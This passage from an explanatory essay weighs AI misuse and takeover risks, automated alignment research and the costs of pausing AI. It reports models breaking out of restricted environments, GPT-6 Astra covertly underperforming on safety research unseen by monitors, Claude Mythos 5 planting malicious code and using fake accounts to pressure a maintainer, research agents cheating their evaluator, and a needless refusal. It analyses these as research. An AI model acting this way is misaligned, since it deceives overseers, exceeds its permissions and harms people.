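| Representation engineering | Researchers change a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest | Probably raises misuse risk, since the same method can make a model less honest. For now, it mostly requires a developer's level of access |
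| Learning from feedback, including constitutional AI | Developers train a model on judgements by people or another AI | Probably raises misuse risk, since it makes models more useful to everyone and a little further training can undo their refusals |
| Corrigibility | The system lets people correct it | Raises misuse risk, since people who can correct its goals can also give it harmful ones |
| Greater agency | The system pursues goals independently over long periods | May lower misuse risk if AGI has the goal of resisting it, but raises the risk from misalignment |
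| Robustness | The system behaves reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions | A good candidate for lowering misuse risk, but could make badly chosen goals harder to change |
| Control | Developers use safeguards that do not depend on the system being aligned | Promising, but difficult to use without other disadvantages |

Whether training a model on feedback increases or reduces misuse depends on the alternative. This training usually teaches models to be harmless as well as helpful, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that harmlessness works against misuse. But they argue that a model without any such training would be much less useful to a criminal. If a company already has a useful model, training it to refuse dangerous requests will probably reduce misuse by ordinary users, even if a skilled attacker can undo that training. It offers much less protection from the company's own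 staff, or from a government that can force them to retrain the model.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not want researchers to give up on alignment, since a technique that makes misuse somewhat easier may still be worth using if it greatly reduces the risk of takeover. They would put more weight on measures that could reduce both risks, such as easing the race between developers, requiring independent assessments before release, and making companies liable for harm. If they are right, people who worry only about misuse have reason to support some of the same restraints as people who worry about takeover.

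### Whether broader alignment could help

Supporters of alignment can reply that AI does not have to obey every order. Developers could train it to respect the law or certain values, and to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse illegal orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI that firmly aimed to resist misuse would usually succeed.

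An AI system that can refuse its developers for good reasons could be dangerous if they gave it the wrong values, because it might also refuse to let them correct the mistake. But if they can still retrain it, they can also remove its objection to coups. One compromise would be to let the system refuse harmful tasks but never resist correction, and to require several independent parties to approve any change to its basic rules. That would make a secret coup harder, though it would not help much if all the parties colluded.

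AI that obeys the law would also protect against some dangers less well than others. A government can change the law or start a war that its own law permits. Gradual disempowerment could be entirely legal, as companies replace workers and officials come to rely on AI advice.

Aligned AI might instead help people repair their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. They also suggest better tools for forecasting, cooperation and bargaining, and faster, more representative democratic processes. Aligned AI could make all of these easier to develop, and people would have little reason to trust a misaligned delegate.

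But aligned AI would also help the people who benefit from weak institutions. A company could have thousands of AI lobbyists while a citizen had a single AI delegate, and all of these systems could be aligned with their owners. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenues and limiting AI's autonomy in some areas, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. A country that adopted strict limits on its own might also fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

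## What the evidence says about whether alignment work is keeping up

Supporters of alignment work expect it to prevent an AI takeover if it improves as fast as AI systems do, but it will not stop wars or coups. These supporters are counting on AI to do more and more of the research. In 2026, several groups measured how well AI does that research, and companies found new kinds of misbehaviour in their latest models.

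### Agents that repair known faults

The most encouraging evidence came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to repair ten known faults in small language models. The faults included sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and deception (defined here as stating something under pressure that the model knew to be false).

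For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed. If training raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40 to 70 percent, the method had closed half the gap. They combined three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They threw out methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one test hidden from the agents.

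The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods improved the hidden test score every time, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

The comparison with humans favors the agents. The 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours to describe a method and no chance to revise it after seeing a result. The agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods at about $4 an hour, and people refine what the agents find. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

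An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave agents a problem closer to the one that superintelligence poses. The agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people would have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic reported that nine agents closed 97 percent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The researchers could calculate that figure because they had the correct answers in reserve, which nobody will have for the hardest work of a superintelligence.

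Chen and colleagues also tested one step in MacAskill's chain of AI generations. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on a general index of AI ability). Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought Opus to 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

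This does support the chain, but only for a very small step, because the two models are almost equally capable and the early version of Opus had already had some alignment training. The audit also covered the same ten faults that Sonnet was trying to repair, so a fault that nobody had thought to look for would have affected neither the score nor the repair.

### Work that is hard to score

Agents need a score to improve against, but Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare faults have no tests. Somebody has to decide what to look for and which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured a small part of that judgement by asking models to choose between two proposals for safety research.

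Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would choose the higher-scored proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time.

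Even that may overstate the model's judgement, because coin flips would match at least 55 of the 92 choices, or 60 percent, about 4 percent of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of many models. Almost all the others were statistically hard to tell from chance, including some that lead on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so part of its difficulty may be in comparing answers to the same question. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), two newer models scored near chance and OpenAI's latest flagship scored below it.

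The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points for disagreeing. The experts also disagreed with each other, and their estimated agreement was only 53 percent before the discussions and filtering. This fits MIRI's complaint that the field has too few people who can tell a sound proposal from a bad one, and means that models have no reliable judge to learn from. To find out whose choices are better, someone would have to carry out the rejected projects as well as the chosen ones.

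Models also struggle with open-ended work outside alignment. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would be particularly harmful in alignment research, where the plan is for models to check one another.

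Poor judgement could defeat automated alignment research even if every agent were honest. Setting sabotage aside, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about research that looks compelling but contains a systematic error that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then train the next system with misplaced confidence. They also set aside the case in which researchers look for a way to align the next system and don't find one, since the developer would then at least know that it had failed.

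Leike's fallback, in which agents do the engineering and people keep making most of the judgements, fits these results well. But under this arrangement a company can do a hundred times as much alignment engineering without gaining much more of the judgement needed to aim it at the right problem.

### How the newest models behaved

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access.

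Supporters of continued alignment work hope that developers will see modest failures early, fix them and be better prepared for the next ones. Zvi Mowshowitz was less reassured, noting that the models had mostly broken out of their restricted environments to report that they had finished a task, and that a model that got out for some other reason might not tell anyone. OpenAI's list of failures could therefore be missing the worst ones. One model escaped to submit a code change to a public contest in training small language models quickly, and six later record-setting entries used that change.

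In November OpenAI described a failure that bears more directly on automated alignment research. According to its report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, changing only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when told the work was capabilities research, and about 10 percent when told it was safety research. Astra's output did not mention that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

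The drop has a fairly benign reading, since it went together with the model's ethical doubts and some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. But a developer that mistakes weak research for the model's best effort cannot correct for it, whereas it could work around an open refusal. If the same gap held across all research, AI would speed up capabilities work 1.6 times as much as safety work. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause.

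In a more alarming incident, also in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test at the UK AI Security Institute and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

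The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so the incident does not show what an ordinary customer's copy would have done. It is still good evidence about alignment, because those safeguards exist for cases where the model's own inclinations are not enough. It also shows how little a developer learns by asking a model what it thinks is right. In its assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

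Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour away, as Leike believes it did with blackmail in 2025, or the models may have become better at recognising a test. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the attack rate alone cannot show how much each contributed.

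These problems persist in the companies' latest releases. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz called OpenAI's November flagship "pretty misaligned". He finds it very good at pleasing an AI grader and poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but a model that aims to please its grader is close to the worst case for automating alignment research.

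Researchers could avoid much of this guesswork if they could read a model's aims directly from its internal workings. The Anthropic team trying to do this changed its priorities in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explained that a complete account of how a model works had proved difficult to reach, and that the team would turn to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools give developers a useful extra check, but they do not provide a way to find out what a model is really aiming at, which MIRI says developers lack.

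### The pace of capabilities

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete about half the time, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. The old estimate was that this length doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

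Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three of its four measures, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR examined figures from OpenAI for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The figures come from one company and cover only its own code, and a sevenfold change in this rate does not mean that useful abilities are growing seven times faster.

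Researchers cannot plot a comparable trend for alignment. Developers can show that a known fault has become rarer, but they have usually trained the model against that fault, and they cannot count faults they have not found. It is therefore hard to prove either that alignment is keeping up or that it is falling behind. The record shows that capabilities are accelerating and that alignment researchers are repairing known faults faster than before, but the newest models produce faults that earlier tests did not cover.

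Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect the gap to widen. Their agents could try many ideas because each attempt took about half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days. Suppose a fault shows up in one task out of a thousand. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once, a tester needs about 3,000 runs. If each run takes half an hour, that is

3,000 × 0.5 = 1,500 machine-hours,

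and if each takes three days, it is

3,000 × 72 = 216,000 machine-hours.

A company could do the longer runs in parallel, but it would still wait three days for any result, and an agent with a 48-hour limit could not finish even one. Long tasks slow all research, but they slow the search for rare failures most, since finding out whether a model can usually do a task takes perhaps a few dozen runs. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that agents run only the most promising ones.

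The agents may also become less honest as the work gets harder. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Eight agents tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of this affected the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

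### Whether success carries over to stronger systems

All of these experiments are on systems that people can still more or less supervise. The dispute about what they imply for stronger systems predates today's models. Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed in an interview for 80,000 Hours that he had argued about it around 2018 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when both worked at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving thought that all the data would come from before a jump in capability, because none of it would describe a system cleverer than the people training it.

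He explains the jump with the board game Go. If developers train a program only to beat one weak opponent, it learns tricks that work against that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. People who grade an AI's work are in the position of the weak opponent. Doing the work well is usually the easiest way to please them while the AI is weaker than they are, but it may find easier ways once it is much stronger.

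Companies hope that AI can help people with the grading, for example by having two models argue in front of a human judge. Beth Barnes tested this idea at OpenAI with human debaters and difficult physics problems. She fixed a series of flaws in the rules, but there was one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake, and if the honest debater could not find the mistake, the judge had little reason to reject the argument. Irving says this problem could affect any method in which AI helps to supervise AI, and that nobody has a good solution. Researchers cannot use current models to learn how serious it will be, because the models' debates break down after a couple of exchanges.

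Irving's other example is Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when they taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Reed suggested that a far more capable model would not make such a crude mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may well improve with ability but thinks people rely on it too much. He had recently asked Claude Fable a question about his rental contract, and it had refused to help because it mistook the question for some kind of cyberattack. This shows that current models still misapply their training, but the error was on the side of caution, so it is not much evidence that they will become dangerous.

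Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind makes a more specific argument for optimism. As Reed summarised it, developers train models on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy, so training will not teach models to attempt it. Irving thinks this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps, because a model that can write a plan in a week and carry out each part in a week may be able to follow the plan for years. He is right that short training tasks put no firm limit on what a model could do. But Shah's argument was about what a model would learn to attempt. To answer it, Irving needs his further claim that nobody has shown why a model that cheats in small ways would behave better when it could gain more.

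In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an October essay for TIME, Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. He uses the number, which he doesn't claim is precise, to express that several basic disagreements about AI are still open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. Someone unable to choose between an argument for a 5 percent risk and one for a 95 percent risk would also end up at 50, and no amount of ordinary testing would move them far unless it showed which argument was right.

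The essay also describes the skills a system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks these are very close to what companies already train for. In the July incident at his former institute, Claude Mythos 5 showed early versions of at least two of these skills when it attacked a software project and tried to manipulate its maintainer.

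An earlier TIME profile reports Irving calling alignment a solvable problem on which progress is slow. He has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, which gives him a professional interest in the claim that the companies' research is not enough. In a public debate in August, Yudkowsky told him that present human institutions could not solve the problem, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (transcript by gustaf, 2026). Yet he wants AI development to slow down now, and in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) he defends limited pauses by single companies.

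Evan Hubinger expects Anthropic to manage the steam-engine version of alignment. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September Hubinger still put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. These views are compatible, because someone can expect companies to deal with nearly all the easily detected problems and still fear the ones they cannot see.

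Paul Christiano makes a similar distinction between the next few models and later ones. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he was speaking for himself on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November. In Patel's summary, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations. He does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a solution while it is rapidly improving itself. That would require it to be good at the research it is currently worst at judging.

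The repairs that carried over to larger models, and Sonnet's work on Opus, support the view that each generation can test the next. The record on prediction is weaker. OpenAI's existing tests did not catch the failures of its long-running model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no difference between safety and capabilities work, so its behavior did not indicate what GPT-6 Astra would do. In both cases the company noticed the problem before anyone suffered serious harm. So far, studying each generation has revealed its own faults while they were still survivable but has been less useful for predicting its successor's, which is enough for safety as long as the next unexpected faults are survivable too.

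Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how relevant it is that current AI systems seem, on the whole, to be pretty nice. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) lists this among their remaining differences, though Patel writes that they agreed on a lot more than he had expected.

### Results that would change the odds

A successful test is strong evidence for a view only if the opposing view made success unlikely. Suppose someone gives even odds to two possibilities: that present methods will keep working beyond human level, and that they work only while people can check the results. Both predict that today's models will usually pass. If a typical test has a 95 percent chance of success in the first case and 85 percent in the second, ten independent successes multiply the odds by

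(0.95 / 0.85)^10 ≈ 3.0,

which takes the first possibility from 50 percent to about 75. A harder test, with a 90 percent chance of success in one case and 30 percent in the other, would do the same in a single attempt. These numbers are invented, and ten tests of similar models are not really independent, so the ordinary tests are worth even less than this. Anyone who wants to settle the dispute should look for tests on which the two sides expect different results.

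| Test | Result that would support the optimists | Result that would support stronger restraint |
|---|---|---|
| A model tries to align a much more capable one in which researchers have hidden several faults | It finds and repairs nearly all of them | It repairs only the faults for which it has tests |
| Developers publish predictions of the next generation's failures before training it | They anticipate most of the serious ones | New kinds of failure keep surprising them |
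| A model does equally difficult safety and capabilities research without knowing that anyone is comparing them | It does both equally well | It does worse on safety, and monitors miss it |
| Two strong models argue in front of a much weaker judge | The judge reaches the right answer even in long disputes | Complicated false arguments continue to win |

OpenAI has already built a comparison between safety and capabilities work, and Chen and colleagues propose training a model on past generations of AI to forecast the failures of future ones. Irving's organisation hopes to show, by proof or by small experiments, that one way of supervising AI works despite a particular obstacle and another does not. Irving says nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that such supervision would work on a superintelligence.

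No result in the middle column would satisfy MIRI completely, because none would come from a system with a real chance to take over, but a run of correct predictions should still shift its view somewhat. Another year of repaired faults should not reassure an optimist much if every new model has new faults that nobody predicted.

Alignment research may not finish in time. Irving thinks the most likely outcome is superintelligence within two to three years. Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. Anthropic's interpretability team has a longer target of 18 months for its new work to produce results.

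## How large a response a given level of risk justifies

People who agree that alignment research may not finish in time still disagree about how drastic the response should be. The answer depends partly on how likely catastrophe is, and also on whether the response would prevent it. A measure as drastic as a worldwide halt can be worth taking against a fairly small risk if it would work, but even a huge risk doesn't justify a measure that would fail.

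### What AI researchers estimate

The best-known survey of AI researchers on this subject is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, led rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the 2024 round surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

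Of the 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that bad, depending on how the question was worded. So the 2024 result is not a dramatic change. Alexander thinks the numbers would be higher now.

The respondents know a lot about building AI, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and even the most eminent researchers disagree widely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 50 percent, while LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

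Someone who cannot tell which expert is right should not just pick the more comfortable answer. Giving equal weight to the two ends of MacAskill's range, 1 and 40 percent, produces an estimate of about 20 percent. An estimate below 5 percent requires about 90 percent confidence in the lower figure. The survey cannot show whether the risk is 5 percent or 50, but it makes a figure near zero hard for an outsider to defend. It is much weaker evidence about policy, since a researcher who wants more safety research might favour a halt or strongly oppose one.

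### The aeroplane and the speculative disasters

Bensinger compared the race to superintelligence to putting a family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. He chose that figure because he thought MacAskill's hopeful view needed several debatable assumptions to all be true, and that it was hard to be more than 90 percent confident that they were, which left at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. He allowed that people might board if it were the only plane out of a war zone, but hoped they would then be loud about how dire the situation was.

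Comparing superintelligence to a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing makes a good case for alarm, since most passengers would refuse to board even at a much lower risk. It is a weaker argument for any particular policy. A family that refuses to board is safe at home, but a company or country that refuses to build superintelligence is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. The version in which the family is fleeing a war zone is closer to the real situation, since everyone has a reason to look for another way out, but it doesn't show which way out is best.

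In his Astral Codex Ten review of the MIRI book, Alexander says he thinks many people resist arguments of this form because they reason that the danger from AI would change everything if it were real, that it is not obviously real, and that changing everything would be inconvenient, so it must not be real. He admits to reasoning this way about falling sperm counts, sudden climate tipping points, collapsing birth rates and dying insects. He asks what people should do when those warning of each disaster say that it is hard to be more than 90 percent sure they are wrong, and that even a 5 or 10 percent risk might justify drastic action.

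In practice, people watch and wait. Alexander thinks that without this habit, society would have overturned everything dozens of times to prevent disasters that never came. His clearest example is overpopulation. Governments forcibly sterilised millions of people to prevent it, and he thinks a truly serious global response would have been orders of magnitude worse. But the same habit failed in early 2020. A very contagious virus had already escaped containment in China, yet the media kept calling a pandemic speculative, and the United States was unprepared when COVID arrived.

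The two cases differ in how likely the disaster was, how much harm the response could do, and how dangerous it was to wait. Sterilisation harmed its victims whether or not the forecast was right, and most of them could never undo it. Stockpiling masks and preparing tests in January 2020 would have wasted some money if the virus had died out. Population growth takes decades, so governments had time to see birth rates fall, but an epidemic can double within days.

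Like COVID, AI may leave little time to react, but the possible responses range from precautions as modest as stockpiling masks to far more drastic measures. A register of large chip clusters would do little damage if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and governments could abolish it. MIRI's draft treaty would do much more damage in that case, because it could last for decades and allows members to bomb data centres as a last resort. Someone can therefore support the register at a level of risk too low to justify the treaty.

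Alexander offers no general rule for telling a real emergency from a false one. He compares the judgment to knowing that blood pouring from the eyes is a reason to call an ambulance and a twinge in the toe is not. But he thinks society invests too little in preventing catastrophes of every kind, and that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts. He criticizes the response to overpopulation for being violent and illiberal, not for trying to prepare. He thinks acting before superintelligence exists is especially important, because it could outwit anyone who tried to react afterwards. So even Alexander, who calls himself a "boring moderate" and puts the risk below 25 percent, does not think watching and waiting is enough.

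### Comparing two projects

The case for a response depends on both the odds of catastrophe and the odds that the response will work. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent, and a donor can pay for one of two projects. More money for alignment research is certain to cut the risk to 18 percent. A campaign for an international agreement may achieve nothing, but if it succeeds, the risk falls to 5 percent.

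The research gains 2 percentage points. The campaign gains 15 points multiplied by its chance of success, *q*, so it is the better choice if

15*q* > 2, or *q* > 0.13.

The donor should therefore choose the campaign if it has more than about a 13 percent chance of success, even though it will probably fail.

Now suppose the risk is 90 percent and alignment is so hard that spending the same money on research only lowers it to 89, while an agreement would lower it to 30. The research reduces the risk by 1 point and a successful campaign reduces it by 60, so the campaign needs only about a 1.7 percent chance of success to match the research. MIRI sees the problem roughly this way, which explains why its staff can support a halt while admitting that governments are not yet willing to agree to one.

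A higher risk does not always favour the campaign, though. The table varies its chance of success at both levels of risk.

| Starting risk | Gain from alignment research | Gain if the campaign succeeds | Chance of success | Expected gain from the campaign | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 15 points | 5% | 0.75 points | Research |
| 20% | 2 points | 15 points | 30% | 4.5 points | Campaign |
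| 90% | 1 point | 60 points | 1% | 0.6 points | Research |
| 90% | 1 point | 60 points | 10% | 6 points | Campaign |

Two people who agree that the risk is 20 percent can still choose different responses if they disagree about whether development can be slowed. A donor who expects doom should fund alignment research if they think an agreement to slow development is almost impossible, while a more optimistic donor should fund the campaign for an agreement if they think governments can be persuaded.

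The result depends on details that the simple version leaves out. If the agreement has a 10 percent chance without the campaign, the donor should count only what the campaign adds, so the campaign would have to raise that chance to more than 23 percent. If a failed campaign made governments more hostile to AI safety and added a percentage point to the risk, the campaign would need about a 19 percent chance of success. If there is an even chance that the extra alignment research achieves nothing, its expected gain halves, and the chance of success the campaign needs falls below 7 percent.

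Nobody knows these numbers well, and people may judge one option more harshly than the other. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* criticizes the AI safety community for responding to huge difficulties in technical alignment with enthusiasm for huge efforts, but treating difficulties in slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. The essay takes no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but says the first guess should be "probably". In the example, someone who enters 1 percent for the campaign without looking into it has decided the question in advance.

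### What extra time does for alignment work

Research and restraint each make the other more useful, although the example treats them as alternatives. A pause without any alignment research, for instance, would mostly postpone the danger.

Suppose again that the risk is 20 percent, that superintelligence is two years away, and that every two years of alignment research at present funding removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Doubling the funding has the same effect as fitting four years of research into those two. An agreement that delays superintelligence by ten years would change the results as follows.

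| Time available | Risk with present funding | Risk with doubled funding | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 16.2% | 1.8 points |
| 12 years | 10.6% | 5.6% | 5 points |

Doubling the funding is worth almost three times as much with the extra decade. So researchers who want their work to matter have a reason to support a slowdown, and supporters of a slowdown have a reason to fund research.

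The same model gives discouraging results if alignment is very hard. At a starting risk of 90 percent, if every two years of research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk, the extra decade brings the risk down to about 85 percent. Getting to 30 percent would take more than two centuries. An agreement would still hold off the danger while it lasted, but ending it safely would require much better research.

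One forum commenter worked out when an individual researcher should switch from doing alignment research to buying time for it. A researcher with *n* years left before transformative AI arrives can contribute *n* years of work. If the researcher instead delays AI by *m* years, and *p* people are doing alignment research, the delay adds *m* × *p* years of work. Buying time is better if

*m* × *p* > *n*.

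With 1,000 researchers and three years left, one person would need to delay AI by just over a day. Few people could be confident of delaying a worldwide industry by even that much. The formula treats every day as equally useful, but if AI systems do most of the alignment research by the end, an extra month then may be worth more than an extra year now. If slowing development keeps researchers from the models they need to study, the extra time is worth less.

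### How two people changed each other's minds

In November 2026, LessWrong contributors Herd and cousin_it debated how people who want to reduce AI risk should divide their money and effort between alignment and slowing AI down (*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, 2026). They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both were willing to publish. They report that each convinced the other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot", which had not happened in their previous debate. They note that people already put substantial money and effort into both options.

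Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a partly humorous summary written by an AI, outlines the debate's final statements. In its account, cousin_it argues that people undervalue activism to slow the race, because AI companies move faster than society can respond. As an example, cousin_it cites Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner who helped make cars safer without working on their technology. cousin_it recommends a fairly modest change, moving some money towards activism at the margin.

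Herd replies that the answer depends on the project and that broad arguments cannot settle it. The reply comes with simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet where readers can enter their own estimates. Herd's top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. People currently judge this mostly by intuition. In the two-project example, that would mean finding out whether the 2-point gain from alignment research is real. The exchange also raises the possibility that some alignment work does net harm by hiding evidence of misalignment, which would make the gain negative.

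By this account, both ended up recommending work on alignment and on slowing AI, together with better models for choosing between them. That makes sense if the best projects in each area are funded first, so that further money achieves less. A donor should then keep funding whichever area has the better next project. But the two agreed more on how to decide than on the right split, since people could accept all of this and still divide a budget very differently.

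### When delay also costs lives

Slowing AI takes money and effort. Some people think it would also lead to more deaths, because superintelligence might cure diseases and perhaps ageing, and anyone who dies before it arrives would miss the benefit.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most developed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". On this view, Bensinger's family would not be safe staying at home, because everyone there is dying too.

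In Bostrom's simplest model, building superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people alive today even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97 percent. If people would otherwise live another *l* years on average, and would live *L* years if superintelligence went well, building it increases life expectancy when the risk is below

1 − *l*/*L*.

A threshold of 97 percent implies that *L* is about 33 times *l*, so someone with 40 years left would have about 1,300 instead. Bostrom has said this model does not show that such a risk is acceptable. It leaves out who benefits and gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first. More realistic versions account for both, and for safety research that makes later development less dangerous. Accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in these versions, and in many of them the best plan is to reach the capability quickly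 and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A more ordinary calculation gives much less extreme results. *Guys I might be an e/acc* (the title refers to "effective accelerationism", the view that technology should advance as fast as possible) assumes 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause and a 10 percent risk of doom. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, the pause would lead to 600 million deaths, or about 7 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. To save more lives than that, it would have to cut the risk from 10 percent to below 3 percent. Even a pause that eliminated the risk would lose more lives than it saved if it lasted longer than about 14 years. If superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths, a ten-year pause would have to cut the risk to about 6 percent.

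Here a moderate risk implies a more moderate response, because the size of the risk limits how long a delay can do more good than harm. On these terms, decades of delay make sense only if the risk is high, but shorter delays are easier to justify. In a forum discussion of this reasoning, one commenter thought it could still support waiting about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI. The commenter suggested that people could meanwhile use controlled systems at about the level of top human experts, which might themselves prevent many deaths. The commenter also thought the reasoning easily supported massive spending on alignment.

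All of these calculations count only living people. Bostrom chose that restriction deliberately, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a note that a full judgement would need other considerations. If future generations count, extinction is a vastly greater loss than 8 billion deaths, and a delay of a few decades is a small one by comparison. Even if only the living count, they may want more than extra years for themselves. Some readers objected that people care about their children's happiness and whether the world goes on, and that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

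Oliver Habryka added that a society willing to accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for every year of faster progress would probably not last a century, since the chance of extinction over 100 years would be

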